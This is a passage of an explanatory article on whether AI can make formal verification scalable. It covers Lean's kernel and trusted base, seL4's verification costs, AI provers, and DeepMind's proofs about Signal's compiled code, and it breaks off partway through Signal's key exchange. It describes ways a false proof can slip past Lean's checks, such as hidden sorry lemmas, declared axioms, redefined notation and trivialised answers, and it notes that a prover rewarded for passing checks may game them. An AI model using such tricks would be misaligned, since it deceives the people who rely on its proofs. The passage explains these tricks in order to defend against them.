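# Can AI make formal verification scalable, and when should machine-found proofs be accepted?

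## How a machine-found proof is stated, searched for and checked

Formal verification means proving, in a form a computer can check, that a theorem holds or that a program meets its specification (the formal statement of what the program should do). Testing tries a program on some inputs, while a proof covers every input the specification allows. People write these proofs in proof assistants, which provide a formal language for statements and proofs and check both mechanically. The best known are Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began in 2013, has become the usual choice for AI work on mathematics. Its shared library, Mathlib, holds more than 270,000 theorems from over 750 contributors, according to slides Lean's developers presented in June 2026.

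Formal verification was rare for decades because a proof assistant requires every step of a proof, and people had to write out the steps that textbooks skip. AI systems now do much of that writing. The same slides describe how Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts. A borrow checker is the part of a compiler that controls which code may use a piece of data. The work came to 39,000 lines of Lean and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Anthropic's model Claude handled the routine cases and repaired broken proofs, but a person still had to devise the new proof strategies.

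A person skimming 39,000 lines of proof is unlikely to catch a mistake, so the value of such a proof depends on the machine's check and on a few assumptions behind that check.

### A small theorem in Lean

In one of his talks de Moura proves the schoolbook formula for adding up the numbers from 1 to n. The definition and the statement look roughly like this:

```lean
def sum (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n > 0 then n + sum (n - 1) else 0

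theorem sum_formula (n : Nat) : 2 * sum n = n * (n + 1)
```

`Nat` is the type of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The first two lines define a function that sums the numbers up to n. The last line is the formal statement, which is not yet proved: for every n, twice that sum equals n times (n + 1). For n = 4, the sum is 10 and both sides equal 20.

To find a proof, de Moura uses induction, and Lean displays what remains to prove after each move. The case n = 0 is immediate, since both sides are 0. For the step from n to n + 1, Lean supplies the assumption that the formula holds for n, and the goal becomes `2 * sum (n + 1) = (n + 1) * (n + 1 + 1)`. Unfolding the definition of `sum` and simplifying turns the left side into `2 * (n + 1 + sum n)`. Multiplying out produces the term `2 * sum n`, and de Moura uses the assumption to replace it with `n * (n + 1)`. Collecting the common factor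 gives `(2 + n) * (n + 1)`, which is the right side with its terms in another order. Applying commutativity twice completes the proof, and Lean reports that no goals remain.

Each of these moves is a tactic, a small program that builds a piece of the proof. A person picked the tactics here, but software can also choose them. Lean includes an automatic tactic, `grind`, that keeps a set of known facts, merges terms it has found to be equal and splits into cases when it can't make further progress. Lean's home page shows `grind` proving Euler's four-square identity, an equation in eight variables, in a single call. A learned prover, which is an AI model trained or prompted to search for formal proofs, can write the whole list of tactics and try again whenever Lean reports an error.

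All of these routes produce a proof term, which is an expression in Lean's core language. For the sum formula, this expression applies the principle of induction to a proof for 0 and a function that turns a proof for any n into a proof for n + 1. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof of it as an expression of that type, much as 7 is an expression of type `Nat`. To check a proof, a part of Lean called the kernel works out the type of the expression and compares it with the statement. The kernel does not search for proofs, and it does not use the tactics that produced the expression.

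### Why nobody has to trust the search

This arrangement satisfies the de Bruijn criterion, named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who designed the proof-checking language Automath in the late 1960s. A proof assistant meets the criterion if it produces complete proofs that a small, separate program can check. A sceptic can then ignore the tactics, the automation and the AI model, and can even write their own checker. A bug in `grind` may waste time, but if `grind` builds an expression incorrectly, the expression has the wrong type and the kernel rejects it.

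The benefit of formal checking is clearest when the search is messy. In *The Equational Theories Project*, Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) took the 4,694 simplest equational laws for a single binary operation, including commutativity and associativity, and asked for every ordered pair whether the first law implies the second. This gave them 22,028,942 questions, and no algorithm can settle such questions in general. Some volunteers worked by hand, while others ran automated theorem provers or searched small multiplication tables by brute force for counterexamples. The hardest single case took months and needed just over 4,000 lines of Lean. No team of moderators could have vetted all this work, so the project required every contribution in Lean, which let people rely on the result without judging the contributors' competence or the quality of their software.

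The kernel cannot catch a mistake in the formal statement, because it checks an expression only against that statement and not against what the statement was meant to say. If de Moura had defined `sum` incorrectly, the kernel would still have checked theorems about the wrong function.

The documentation of Lean's *Comparator*, a tool for judging proofs from untrusted sources, gives a more pointed example. Suppose that a competition asks whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to the prime numbers, is true or false. The organisers leave a blank for the answer, expecting "true" or "false", and ask for a proof that the hypothesis holds exactly when the answer does. A contestant can instead fill the blank with the hypothesis itself. The theorem then states that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself, which takes one line to prove, and the proof passes every mechanical check.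 Lean's developers conclude that such answers always need further review, possibly by a human.

### What has to be right

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a checked result to mean what people take it to mean. It contains the following parts, starting with the one closest to the reader.

1. The statement, with every definition that it uses. Lean's conventions can surprise even mathematicians: on natural numbers, subtraction stops at zero, so 2 − 5 is 0. The definition of `sum` contains `n - 1` and is safe only because it treats n = 0 separately.
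2. The axioms, the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. Three are standard. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has one. `Quot.sound` allows a proof to treat related objects as equal after grouping them together. Logicians have shown that Lean's logic with these axioms is consistent if ordinary set theory is consistent together with infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", which are infinite sizes too large for ordinary set theory to prove that they exist.
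3. The kernel. It is small by the standards of modern software, but it is still a program. When Carneiro (2024) wrote a second checker in Lean itself, called Lean4Lean, and set about proving parts of the kernel correct, the work exposed a soundness bug, a fault that lets a checker accept a proof of something false.
4. The software and hardware that run the kernel: the compiler that built it, the operating system and the processor.
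5. For proofs about programs, the model of the machine. A theorem about machine code is a theorem about someone's mathematical description of a processor. Kraken, a description of x64 processors written in Lean, covers sequential programs that compute with common registers and memory. If the description of an instruction is wrong, the theorem remains true and the program may still fail. Developers can also move this boundary. For SampCert, a Lean library for privacy-preserving statistics that Amazon uses, they wrote a special program to extract runnable code, and so they trust that extractor in place of Lean's compiler.

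A theorem's statement carries more risk than Lean's axioms or kernel. Every Lean proof uses the same axioms and kernel, so a fault in either has many chances to be noticed. But each new theorem has its own statement, which perhaps only a few people will ever read closely.

### Lean's validation steps

Lean's reference manual describes a series of increasingly strict checks, and how many a user should run depends on the source of the proof. It distinguishes honest authors, who may make mistakes but want a valid proof, from malicious ones, who exploit bugs or disguise what the theorem states. Lean's developers put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. This is a sensible default, because a prover that is rewarded whenever the checker accepts its output has an incentive to produce anything that passes, whether or not it is a proof.

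To see what each check adds, suppose someone wants to pass off a false variant of the formula above, `2 * sum n = n * (n + 2)`, as a theorem. The variant fails at n = 1, where the left side is 2 and the right side is 3.

**Compiling.** In the editor, blue double check marks appear next to a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, and a build without errors or warnings gives the same assurance. A straightforward attempt to prove the false formula fails here because no tactic can complete the proof. Lean's keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and using it in the theorem triggers a warning. So compiling catches unfinished proofs and accidental bugs in tactics, but it misses gaps elsewhere. If the cheat states the false formula as a lemma in another file, "proves" it there with `sorry` and then cites it, the check marks still appear.

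Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every unproved assumption on which a theorem depends, directly or indirectly, including those in imported files. Lean converts each `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, into an axiom called `sorryAx`, which then appears in the list. The list also includes any axiom that someone has declared to cheat and used in the proof. An ordinary proof depends on at most the three standard axioms.

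The audit also flags native evaluation. Some proofs depend on a long calculation, which the kernel does slowly. A user can instead have Lean compile and run the calculation, which is faster, and accept the result as an axiom. This adds the compiler to the trusted base, along with every hand-optimised routine that replaces a slower definition. If one of those routines disagrees with its definition, a user can prove a false theorem. Since version 4.29.0, each calculation done through Lean's standard tactics has its own axiom, with `_native` in the name. Earlier versions used a single axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`, for all of them, and external checkers could not re-check such proofs because they had no access to the compiler.

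The audit does not recheck the theorems that Lean has recorded as accepted, so a false one can still pass. Tactics can run arbitrary code, including low-level functions that add a theorem to the record without sending it to the kernel. A false formula added this way may leave no suspicious axiom for the audit to find.

**Replay.** `lean4checker` reads the compiled files and, with the option `--fresh`, rechecks everything in them with the kernel, including the imports. The inserted formula now fails. Replay also catches bugs in how Lean keeps track of accepted theorems when it processes files in parallel. Lean's developers recommend running it as part of a project's automated builds. However, it relies on the format of the compiled files, which an attacker could corrupt, and building the project may already have run hostile code on the user's machine. Replay also doesn't detect misleading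 notation. The cheat can redefine the notation so that the screen shows `2 * sum n = n * (n + 2)` while the underlying statement is harmless and true, and replay will correctly accept the proof of that underlying statement.

To use the comparator, the person who poses the problem first writes a challenge file containing the statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The prover submits a solution file with the same statement and a real proof. The comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can access, and exports the result in a plain format. Outside the sandbox, it then checks that the two statements match exactly, including every definition they depend on, so a solution that redefines the statement's notation fails. It also checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms and that the kernel accepts it.

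Compiling the solution before running the comparator, even for a quick look, removes the protection, because the solution's code may have altered the challenge file. The sandbox also has flaws, and the tool's documentation includes a workaround for one that Linux 7.1 is due to fix.

**Independent checkers.** Lean's comparator used to rely on the official kernel alone, according to an earlier edition of the manual. Lean's release notes acknowledge that some past kernel bugs also affected checks through the comparator. It can now run several separately written kernels on the same proof, so a false proof has to exploit a fault in every checker the user runs. The current manual recommends this setting, `--paranoid`, for any proof that may be malicious. Besides the official kernel, Lean ships with two verified kernels (con-leche and con-ron), Carneiro's partly verified Lean4Lean, and nanoda, which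 is written in Rust.

The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, ran 36 of these programs in November 2026 on 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all the invalid ones. Nine entries accepted at least one, though none of the nine ships with Lean. Six entries accepted the same invalid proof. Some of the six are variants of one another, but people who implement the same rules can evidently misread the same rule, so using several checkers gives less protection than it would if their errors were independent.

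A challenge file that states the wrong theorem passes all of these checks, so someone has to read the statement and its definitions to catch the error.

### A counterexample, a written proof and a formal proof

Proof assistants are one way to check what a machine has found, but sometimes a simpler method is enough. Three results from 2026 show the range of methods.

The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller put in its current form in 1939, concerns maps built from polynomials. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches space near each point, and wherever the determinant is nonzero, the map is reversible nearby. Keller's conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse. On July 20, 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Claude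 Fable. It sends (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone who can do algebra can check the example. The point (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0), since every term with an x or a y vanishes. The point (1, −3/2, 13/2) goes there too. Here 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, so the first coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Since two different points go to the same place, the map has no inverse of any kind. The remaining step is to show that the determinant is constant. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, calls that calculation tedious but simple, and the answer is −2 everywhere. The example settles the question in every dimension from three upwards but leaves it open in two dimensions.

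Whether the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is correct doesn't depend on how it was found. After the announcement, Cook asked Claude whether mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true, and Claude replied that no counterexample existed, but the polynomials still work. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* pointed out that the whole map fits in one social media post, which made it easy for others to verify.

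Few results come in such a convenient form. Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946 concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected the maximum to grow only slightly faster than n. No single arrangement of points can refute this, because the conjecture is about growth as n increases without limit. A disproof needs an argument that covers infinitely many arrangements, and someone has to follow that argument. An internal OpenAI model produced such a disproof in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified it, according to "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning..." (The Decoder, May 2026).

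Expert readers have an advantage over the kernel. They work in the language in which mathematicians pose the problem, so no translation can go wrong, and they notice if a proof answers a slightly different question. They may also learn something from the proof. But having nine specialists read one proof takes a lot of expert time, and specialists miss things. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a "trust bottleneck" that predates AI, in which no researcher can check every result that new work depends on, so mathematicians rely on people and journals they already trust. Relying on that trust becomes harder when large numbers of machine-written proofs come from no particular person.

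A formal proof spares people most of the reading. The Simons Foundation reports that early in 2026 a 23-year-old used ChatGPT and Lean to solve Erdős Problem 1196, open for 60 years, in just over 80 minutes of computing time. Formal proofs can also be far too long for anyone to read. One file in the Kernel Arena's test suite, named navier-stokes-euler after the equations of fluid flow, is 1.5 gigabytes. The official kernel checks it in about 11 minutes of processor time, and the fastest entry takes around a fortieth of that. The arena's version of Lean4Lean wrongly rejects the file. This kind of error doesn't let false results through, but someone has to find its cause.

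People still have to read the definitions behind a machine-checked theorem, as the formalised Jacobian counterexample shows. Lean versions appeared on the day of the announcement, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) presented an Isabelle version a day later in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They had to define polynomials, their partial derivatives and what it means for a polynomial map to have a polynomial inverse. A reader who wants to rely on their theorem can skip the proofs but has to agree with those definitions. To make that easier, Ramos and his co-authors also prove that their derivative, which they define by rules for manipulating symbols, agrees with the ordinary derivative from calculus over the complex numbers.

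## The seL4 operating system kernel and the cost of verified software

Anyone who relies on a proof about a program likewise has to agree with the program's specification. Before AI could help, the standard example of how much work such a proof takes was seL4, an operating system kernel that a research group in Sydney built and verified in Isabelle between 2005 and 2009. An operating system's kernel, which is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant, runs with unlimited access to the hardware, so a single fault in it can crash the machine or give an attacker access to everything on it. seL4 is a microkernel, so its designers kept this privileged part as small as they could and moved jobs such as controlling devices into ordinary programs. The finished proof was 200,000 lines long, for a kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

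### Three descriptions of one kernel

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved the kernel's functional correctness, which means that its C code does only what an abstract specification allows. Their paper, *seL4*, describes the kernel at three levels of detail. The levels differ, for example, in how they describe the scheduler, which decides which thread of a program runs next.

- The abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any thread that is ready to run, or idle. This takes a few lines of Isabelle.
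- The executable specification fixes a policy. The scheduler searches its queues from the highest priority to the lowest, takes the first ready thread and idles only if it finds none.
- The C code follows the same policy using pointers, linked lists and 32-bit words.

The programmers first wrote a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation. A tool translated the prototype into Isabelle to produce the executable specification. The programmers then wrote the C code by hand to make it fast.

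To connect two levels, the group proved that the upper level permits everything the lower level does, a property called refinement. They first defined when a detailed state, with its queues and pointers, represents an abstract state, in which the ready threads are a set. Then, for each kernel operation, they showed that if the detailed state represents the abstract state beforehand, the abstract specification permits a step after which the new detailed state represents the new abstract state. For example, when the executable scheduler takes a thread from a queue, the proof has to show that this thread belongs to the abstract set of ready threads. One refinement proof links the C to the executable specification and another links the executable specification to the abstract one, so together they link the C to the abstract specification.

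The scheduler is safe only if every entry in its queues points to a thread. A fact like this, which holds before and after every operation, is called an invariant. The group proved more than 150 of them. Invariants take a lot of work to prove because each one depends on the whole kernel. Even if the code that manages the queues keeps them intact, a stray write elsewhere could corrupt them.

The theorem covers anything that programs running on seL4 might do, including malicious programs. Given its assumptions, the kernel never crashes, never follows a null pointer and always finishes a call. Klein and colleagues grant that a cynic could call this a proof that the kernel has exactly the same bugs as its specification. They reply that the specification is shorter and much easier to reason about. At 4,900 lines of Isabelle, it still takes real work to read. The group later used it to prove that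 a program on seL4 can't change data without permission. They only had to prove this for the abstract specification, since refinement carried the result over to the C code.

### What the proof takes on trust

The 2009 proof assumed that the C compiler, assembly code, hardware and cache management were correct. It also left out the 1,200 lines of C that boot the kernel, so it covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page by the Sydney group Trustworthy Systems. On some processors, a separate tool now proves that the compiled machine code does what the C code does, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

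The remaining assumptions, listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, also constrain people who build on the kernel. Some devices write to memory without going through the processor and could overwrite the kernel. The proof assumes that they don't, so developers have to verify the drivers for those devices separately. The proof that programs can't learn each other's secrets covers only the channels in the hardware model, which don't include timing.

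The seL4 project reports that more than 15 years of testing and use have revealed no functional correctness defect in verified code. Over the same period, its developers found small defects in every class of code and assumption outside the proof, including the boot code and the assumptions about compilers and hardware. This is the project's own record, but the code is open source and hundreds of tests run on every change, so a serious counterexample would be hard to hide.

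### What the 20 person-years include

The effort usually reported for seL4 is 20 person-years. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) breaks the work down as follows, using estimates it describes as rough and conservative.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and programming the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools, libraries and frameworks | 9 |
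| Writing the two specifications | 0.5 |
| Proving that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
| Proving that the C refines the executable specification | 3 |
| Total | 22.7 |

The familiar figure therefore covers verification alone, at 20.5 person-years, and leaves out the kernel. Nearly half of it paid for tools that other projects could reuse. Klein and his co-authors estimated that a similar kernel would need only 6 person-years of verification and 2 of development. They put seL4's cost at $362 per line of code, compared with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a certification that gives weaker assurance. (The 2009 paper has $10,000, which the later one corrects as a typo.)

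The half person-year for the specifications understates the work of deciding what the kernel should do. The executable specification took little extra work because it came from the Haskell prototype, but the prototype itself took about 2 person-years. The first refinement proof then required some 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one, about half of them because of bugs in the design or algorithms. The 8 person-years for that proof therefore include part of the work of specifying the kernel.

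About 80% of the effort in the proof, or more than six person-years, went into establishing invariants. This work was not all routine, because someone has to notice that the proof needs an invariant and find a version that is true before proving it.

Testing and early use had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before the group began verifying it, and the proof uncovered another 144. Many were typos, but a typo in a kernel can crash it or open a security hole.

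### Why changes to the code break the proof

A proof applies to one exact version of a program. After a programmer edits a function, some lemmas about it may be false, and others may still be true but need a new proof because the old steps no longer work. Invariants extend the work beyond that function, because a new operation must preserve every existing invariant, and a new invariant must be preserved by every existing operation.

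The cost of repair therefore depends less on the number of changed lines than on how many invariants they touch. Klein and colleagues give three examples:

- A new system call that bundled several existing ones took a day to design and implement, and adjusting the proof took about a week at most.
- Interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several months to add and another 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify, about a third of the time the group had already spent on verification.
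- "Reply capabilities", which are single-use permissions to answer a message, changed less than 5% of the code but cost about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

The last change took so much work because the kernel now created and deleted permissions in the middle of other operations. Deleting a permission is safe only when many conditions hold, and the group had to prove those conditions along many new paths through the code. Some did not hold on those paths, so the group had to change existing invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

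A proof can even break when the program stays the same. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes memory-handling code that he had proved correct seven years earlier in SPARK, a programming language designed for proof. The newest version of the prover searches differently and no longer finds the proof. Ochem, an executive at AdaCore, expected the repair to take several days, put it off for years and finally gave it to an AI agent. Proof repair suits an AI agent because the statement to be proved already exists and the old proof shows roughly how the argument should go.

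### A language model tries seL4's theorems

seL4's proofs are public, so researchers can use them to test automatic provers. At the systems conference OSDI in July 2026, He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, presented a system that combines a small language model with Isabelle's own automation. It builds a proof one step at a time:

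1. The model receives the current proof state, meaning the available assumptions and the goals that remain, and suggests 128 possible next steps.
2. Isabelle runs each suggestion. If a step cites a lemma that doesn't exist, the system substitutes existing lemmas with similar names. If a tactic doesn't apply, it tries the same lemmas with other common tactics.
3. Two Isabelle tools look for counterexamples to the goals that result. The system drops any goal that is false, along with duplicates.
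4. The system ranks the remaining states by how probable the model considers the steps leading to them, and continues from the best.
5. If the search runs out of attempts, the 16 best states go to Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that passes goals to outside automated provers and turns their answers back into Isabelle proofs.

The benchmark contains 29,125 theorems from seL4. The training set has 26,081 of them, split into 181,887 pairs of a proof state and the step a person took next. The rest are for testing, including 852 theorems from parts of the project that are absent from the training data.

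| Method | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Selene (GPT-4o writes a whole proof) | 5.6% |
| Isabelle's basic automatic tactics | 5.9% |
| FVEL (a trained model writes a whole proof) | 7.8% |
| Sledgehammer alone | 40.3% |
| New system with Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 70.4% |
| New system with Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper's counts of 2,167 proved and 692 unsolved theorems would give 75.8%, which differs slightly from the reported figure but does not change the ranking. The Mistral version still proved 69.8% of theorems from the unfamiliar parts of seL4. Without the training, the same search with the same Mistral model proved nothing. The system's proofs mostly looked unlike the originals, and the longer the original, the less they resembled it, which reduces the concern that the model had memorised public proofs.

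The system tends to fail on theorems with long proofs. It succeeded about 20% of the time when the human proof exceeds ten lines. In one set of 241 failures, Isabelle rejected roughly 70% of the 7.77 million steps the system tried, most often because they cited lemmas or other names that did not exist in that context. Most of the searches got more than ten steps deep before running out of attempts, and Sledgehammer could not finish any of the 241. The benchmark itself may have caused a few of the failures, since extracting a theorem from its surroundings can drop an assumption it needs.

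These models are tiny by the standards of 2026, so 77.6% isn't the most AI can achieve. The larger GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro failed on a sample theorem that people prove in three steps, but AI systems have since improved greatly. In November 2026, ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* reported that Google DeepMind's agents had written more than six million lines of Lean in four weeks to verify the Signal encryption code.

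### How much labour a proved theorem saves

The theorems that the system proved account for only 36.2% of the lines of human proof in the test. This is lower than the share of theorems it proved because short proofs are common and easy. If nine theorems have one-line proofs and a tenth needs 41 lines, a prover that handles only the first nine has proved 90% of the theorems but saved people from writing only 18% of the lines.

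He and colleagues also report that their system saves 79.8% of expert effort when it works with a person. They gave it the first tenth of each human proof, then the first two tenths and so on, and counted the part it could finish alone as effort saved. But they averaged over theorems, so a one-line proof counts as much as a fifty-line proof. Theorems that the system proved without help contribute 77.6 of the 79.8 points, so the help made little difference. Even when given nine tenths of the human proof, the system failed to finish 14% of the theorems.

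Counting lines is fairer, but it still overstates the prover's contribution, because the benchmark supplies every lemma and invariant, which people had to devise in the original project. If labour were proportional to lines, automating 36.2% of seL4's 11 person-years of proof would save about 4 person-years out of 22.7.

A stronger prover could write all of the proofs, but the remaining work would still limit how much effort it saves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project needs 10 person-years, 8 for proof and 2 for specification. If proof no longer takes any effort, the project still needs 2 person-years for specification, and better proving cannot reduce that further. In general, if proof is a share p of the work and the effort it takes falls by a factor of k, the effort for the whole project falls by a factor of 1 / (1 − p + p/k). With p at 80%, a tenfold reduction in proof effort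 reduces the total by a factor of only about 3.6.

seL4's real figures come close to this example once the tools exist. Kernel, specifications and proofs together took 13.7 person-years, and the proofs were 80% of that. Free proofs would leave 2.7 person-years, again about a fifth, though most of the remainder would be designing and programming the kernel. AI can now do much of the programming too. What is left after that is deciding what the kernel should do, and seL4's accounts spread that work over the prototype, the specifications and the proof.

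### Will verification become mainstream?

In *Prediction* (December 2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicts that AI will take formal verification from a fringe pursuit to normal practice. He starts from seL4, where each line of C needed about 23 lines of proof and half a day of a specialist's time. With that much work required, most developers sensibly prefer to live with bugs. He expects AI to write proofs without expert guidance within a few years, which would make verification worth the effort. AI also makes verification more necessary, because people can't carefully review all the code it writes. Proofs suit language models unusually well, because a proof checker rejects their mistakes and they can then try again. Eventually, he suggests, programmers will read AI-written code as rarely as they now read the machine code that a compiler produces.

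Others share his diagnosis. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software to one persistent problem, the need to write proofs by hand. Investors and AI companies are acting on the same idea. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that the companies hoping to verify the world's software using Lean include Anthropic, OpenAI and the startups &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence.

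Part of the case against the prediction has already weakened. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Anthropic's coding agent could complete many complex proof steps alone but needed an expert to manage the project. In the Signal project, agents did far more of the work, although human experts still reviewed every specification.

Specification is the harder problem. Metz points out that someone has to define how a program should behave before an AI system can prove anything about it, and that designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people use it. Kleppmann accepts that writing a specification takes expertise and careful thought, but says it is vastly easier than writing proofs by hand. seL4 partly supports him, but it is a favourable case because it has only six system calls and its engineers could say precisely what each should do. The requirements for a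 hospital's booking system are vaguer and change more often, and much of what its users expect may never have been written down. Kleppmann hopes that AI will help translate such expectations into formal language, and he considers the risk of losing something in translation manageable. But the proof checker, which makes AI-written proofs acceptable, does not check whether an AI-written specification is right.

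He also overstates how reliable the checker is when he describes it as a small, verified program that a false proof has virtually no chance of getting past. Some checkers have been at least partly verified, but Lean's official kernel has had soundness bugs.

Another difficulty is that people depend on whole systems, where a verified part may sit among many unverified ones. In the abstracts seL4 (2026) published for its annual summit, Anjana Rajan of Atalanta warns that a system can be unpredictable even when every component behaves exactly as proved. Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, which builds products on seL4, is more optimistic and thinks AI is rapidly lowering the barrier to entry. He blames the slow adoption so far largely on the field itself, for promising too much and building tools that are painful to use and barely work together.

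Cheaper proofs also do little good if nobody has a reason to pay for them. Kleppmann notes that users bear much of the cost of bugs, so developers have less reason to prevent them. Regulation could change this, but it has sometimes made verification less worthwhile. June Andronick, who heads the seL4 Foundation, found that a draft European cybersecurity standard for operating systems did not mention formal verification. The maker of a verified system would have had to produce weaker evidence as well, such as a scan for memory errors that the proof had already ruled out. The drafters have since accepted three additions from her that recognise proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality. The European law behind the standard applies in full from December 2027.

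## The Signal encryption library and proofs about machine code

The original seL4 proof ended at the C code, so anyone relying on it also had to trust the compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind announced proofs about the instructions themselves. Its system, AlphaProof Code, uses AI agents to write specifications and proofs in Lean. DeepMind applied it to libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. WhatsApp and Google Messages use the same encryption protocol. DeepMind's technical paper *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof. The work took four weeks.

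Cryptographers had analysed Signal's protocol many times, by hand and with automated tools, but mostly as a design. An implementation of a sound design can still be insecure, for instance if a programmer forgets to check a signature or delete an old key.

### Why the team verified the compiled program

Compilers rewrite programs heavily to make them fast, and they have bugs. libsignal is written in Rust, so a proof about its source code relies on a formal description of what Rust programs mean and on a compiler that preserves that meaning. DeepMind's team avoided relying on either by starting from the binary, the file of instructions that the compiler produces. They compiled libsignal for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm instruction set that most phones use.

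A small example shows how such a proof works. A compiler might turn a function that tests whether two numbers are equal into three instructions:

```
cmp  x0, x1
cset x0, eq
ret
```

The registers `x0` and `x1`, small storage slots in the processor, hold the two numbers at the start. `cmp` compares them and sets a flag if they are equal. `cset` writes 1 to `x0` if the flag is set and 0 otherwise, and `ret` returns to the code that called the function.

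Proving anything about these instructions in Lean first requires a semantics, which defines the machine's state (its registers, flags, memory and the address of the next instruction) and how each kind of instruction changes it. The theorem is that for all a and b, if the machine starts at `cmp` with a in `x0` and b in `x1`, then after three steps it is back in the calling code, with 1 in `x0` if a = b and 0 if not. The proof applies the definitions of the three instructions in turn and doesn't involve Rust or the compiler. If a compiler bug had produced `ne` ("not equal") instead of `eq`, the theorem would be false.

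Real programs also loop, call other functions and write to memory. A proof has to show, for example, that a function filling one area of memory does not change the key stored next to it. This makes proofs about machine code very long. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, 5.3 million of the lines are about the machine code and just over 1.2 million are about the reasoning behind the protocol.

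Verifying the binary removes the Rust compiler from the trusted base but adds the AArch64 semantics and a model of how Linux runs a program and handles its system calls (requests for things like memory or input).

This is probably a good trade-off. Arm documents what each instruction does, and developers can test a model of these instructions by running them on a real chip and comparing the results. The model also works for programs in any language that compiles to AArch64, so people on other projects can reuse it and may find its faults.

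Another way to avoid trusting the compiler is to verify it. The best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler with a proof in Rocq that its output behaves as the source code does. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents working in parallel ported CompCert to Lean in six weeks. But CompCert compiles C, so it can't replace the Rust compiler that Signal uses.

The compiler still matters to anyone who uses Signal on a phone. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the binary DeepMind verified was a harness, a small command-line program linked with libsignal. A phone runs a different file, which Signal compiled separately for its app. ETV Bharat quotes DeepMind's researchers as saying that the proofs reach the exact code running on devices, which overstates the result. To conclude anything about the app, a user has to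 trust that the compiler also translated libsignal correctly there, or someone has to repeat the proof for the app's file.

### How people and agents divided the work

The team first set the scope and wrote instructions for agents with different roles, such as writing specifications, proving theorems and coordinating the others. The agents, which ran on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model, then wrote the Lean definitions of AArch64 instructions and of Linux processes before proving anything about Signal.

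Next, people and models together translated Signal's security goals into Lean, and human experts reviewed every specification. The prover agents then looked for proofs on their own. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. As with the comparator's challenge file, an agent could not make its task easier by changing the theorem.

Finally, agents audited the result and flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to review again. That is about 65,000 lines if "codebase" means the whole Lean development. A second look helps most with the definitions and assumptions, because the kernel takes them as given. But a model that misses a subtle error while drafting a specification may miss it again while auditing, which makes the experts' own review of the specifications more important.

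Chaudhuri told Wired that the team does not want AI to write both the goals and the proofs. He compared this to students taking an exam they wrote themselves, according to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*. DeepMind's arrangement is a compromise in which models helped draft the goals and people approved them.

### How Signal agrees on keys and changes them

Signal begins a conversation with a key exchange called PQXDH. It builds on Diffie–Hellman, a method from the 1970s in which each person has a private key and publishes a public key computed from it. Each person combines their own private key with the other's public key, and both get the same secret. An eavesdropper who sees only the public keys can't feasibly compute the secret with an ordinary computer, but could with a large quantum computer. PQXDH therefore adds a newer method that no known quantum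 algorithm breaks. If Alice wants to write to Bob while he is offline, PQXDH works as follows.

1. Bob has already left several public keys on Signal's server, one of them for the post-quantum method.
2. Alice downloads these keys and checks Bob's signatures on them.
3. She combines her private keys with Bob's public keys in three or four Diffie–Hellman calculations. She also creates a fresh secret in a form that only Bob's post-quantum private key can unlock.
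4. She feeds all the results into a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and gets a single shared key.
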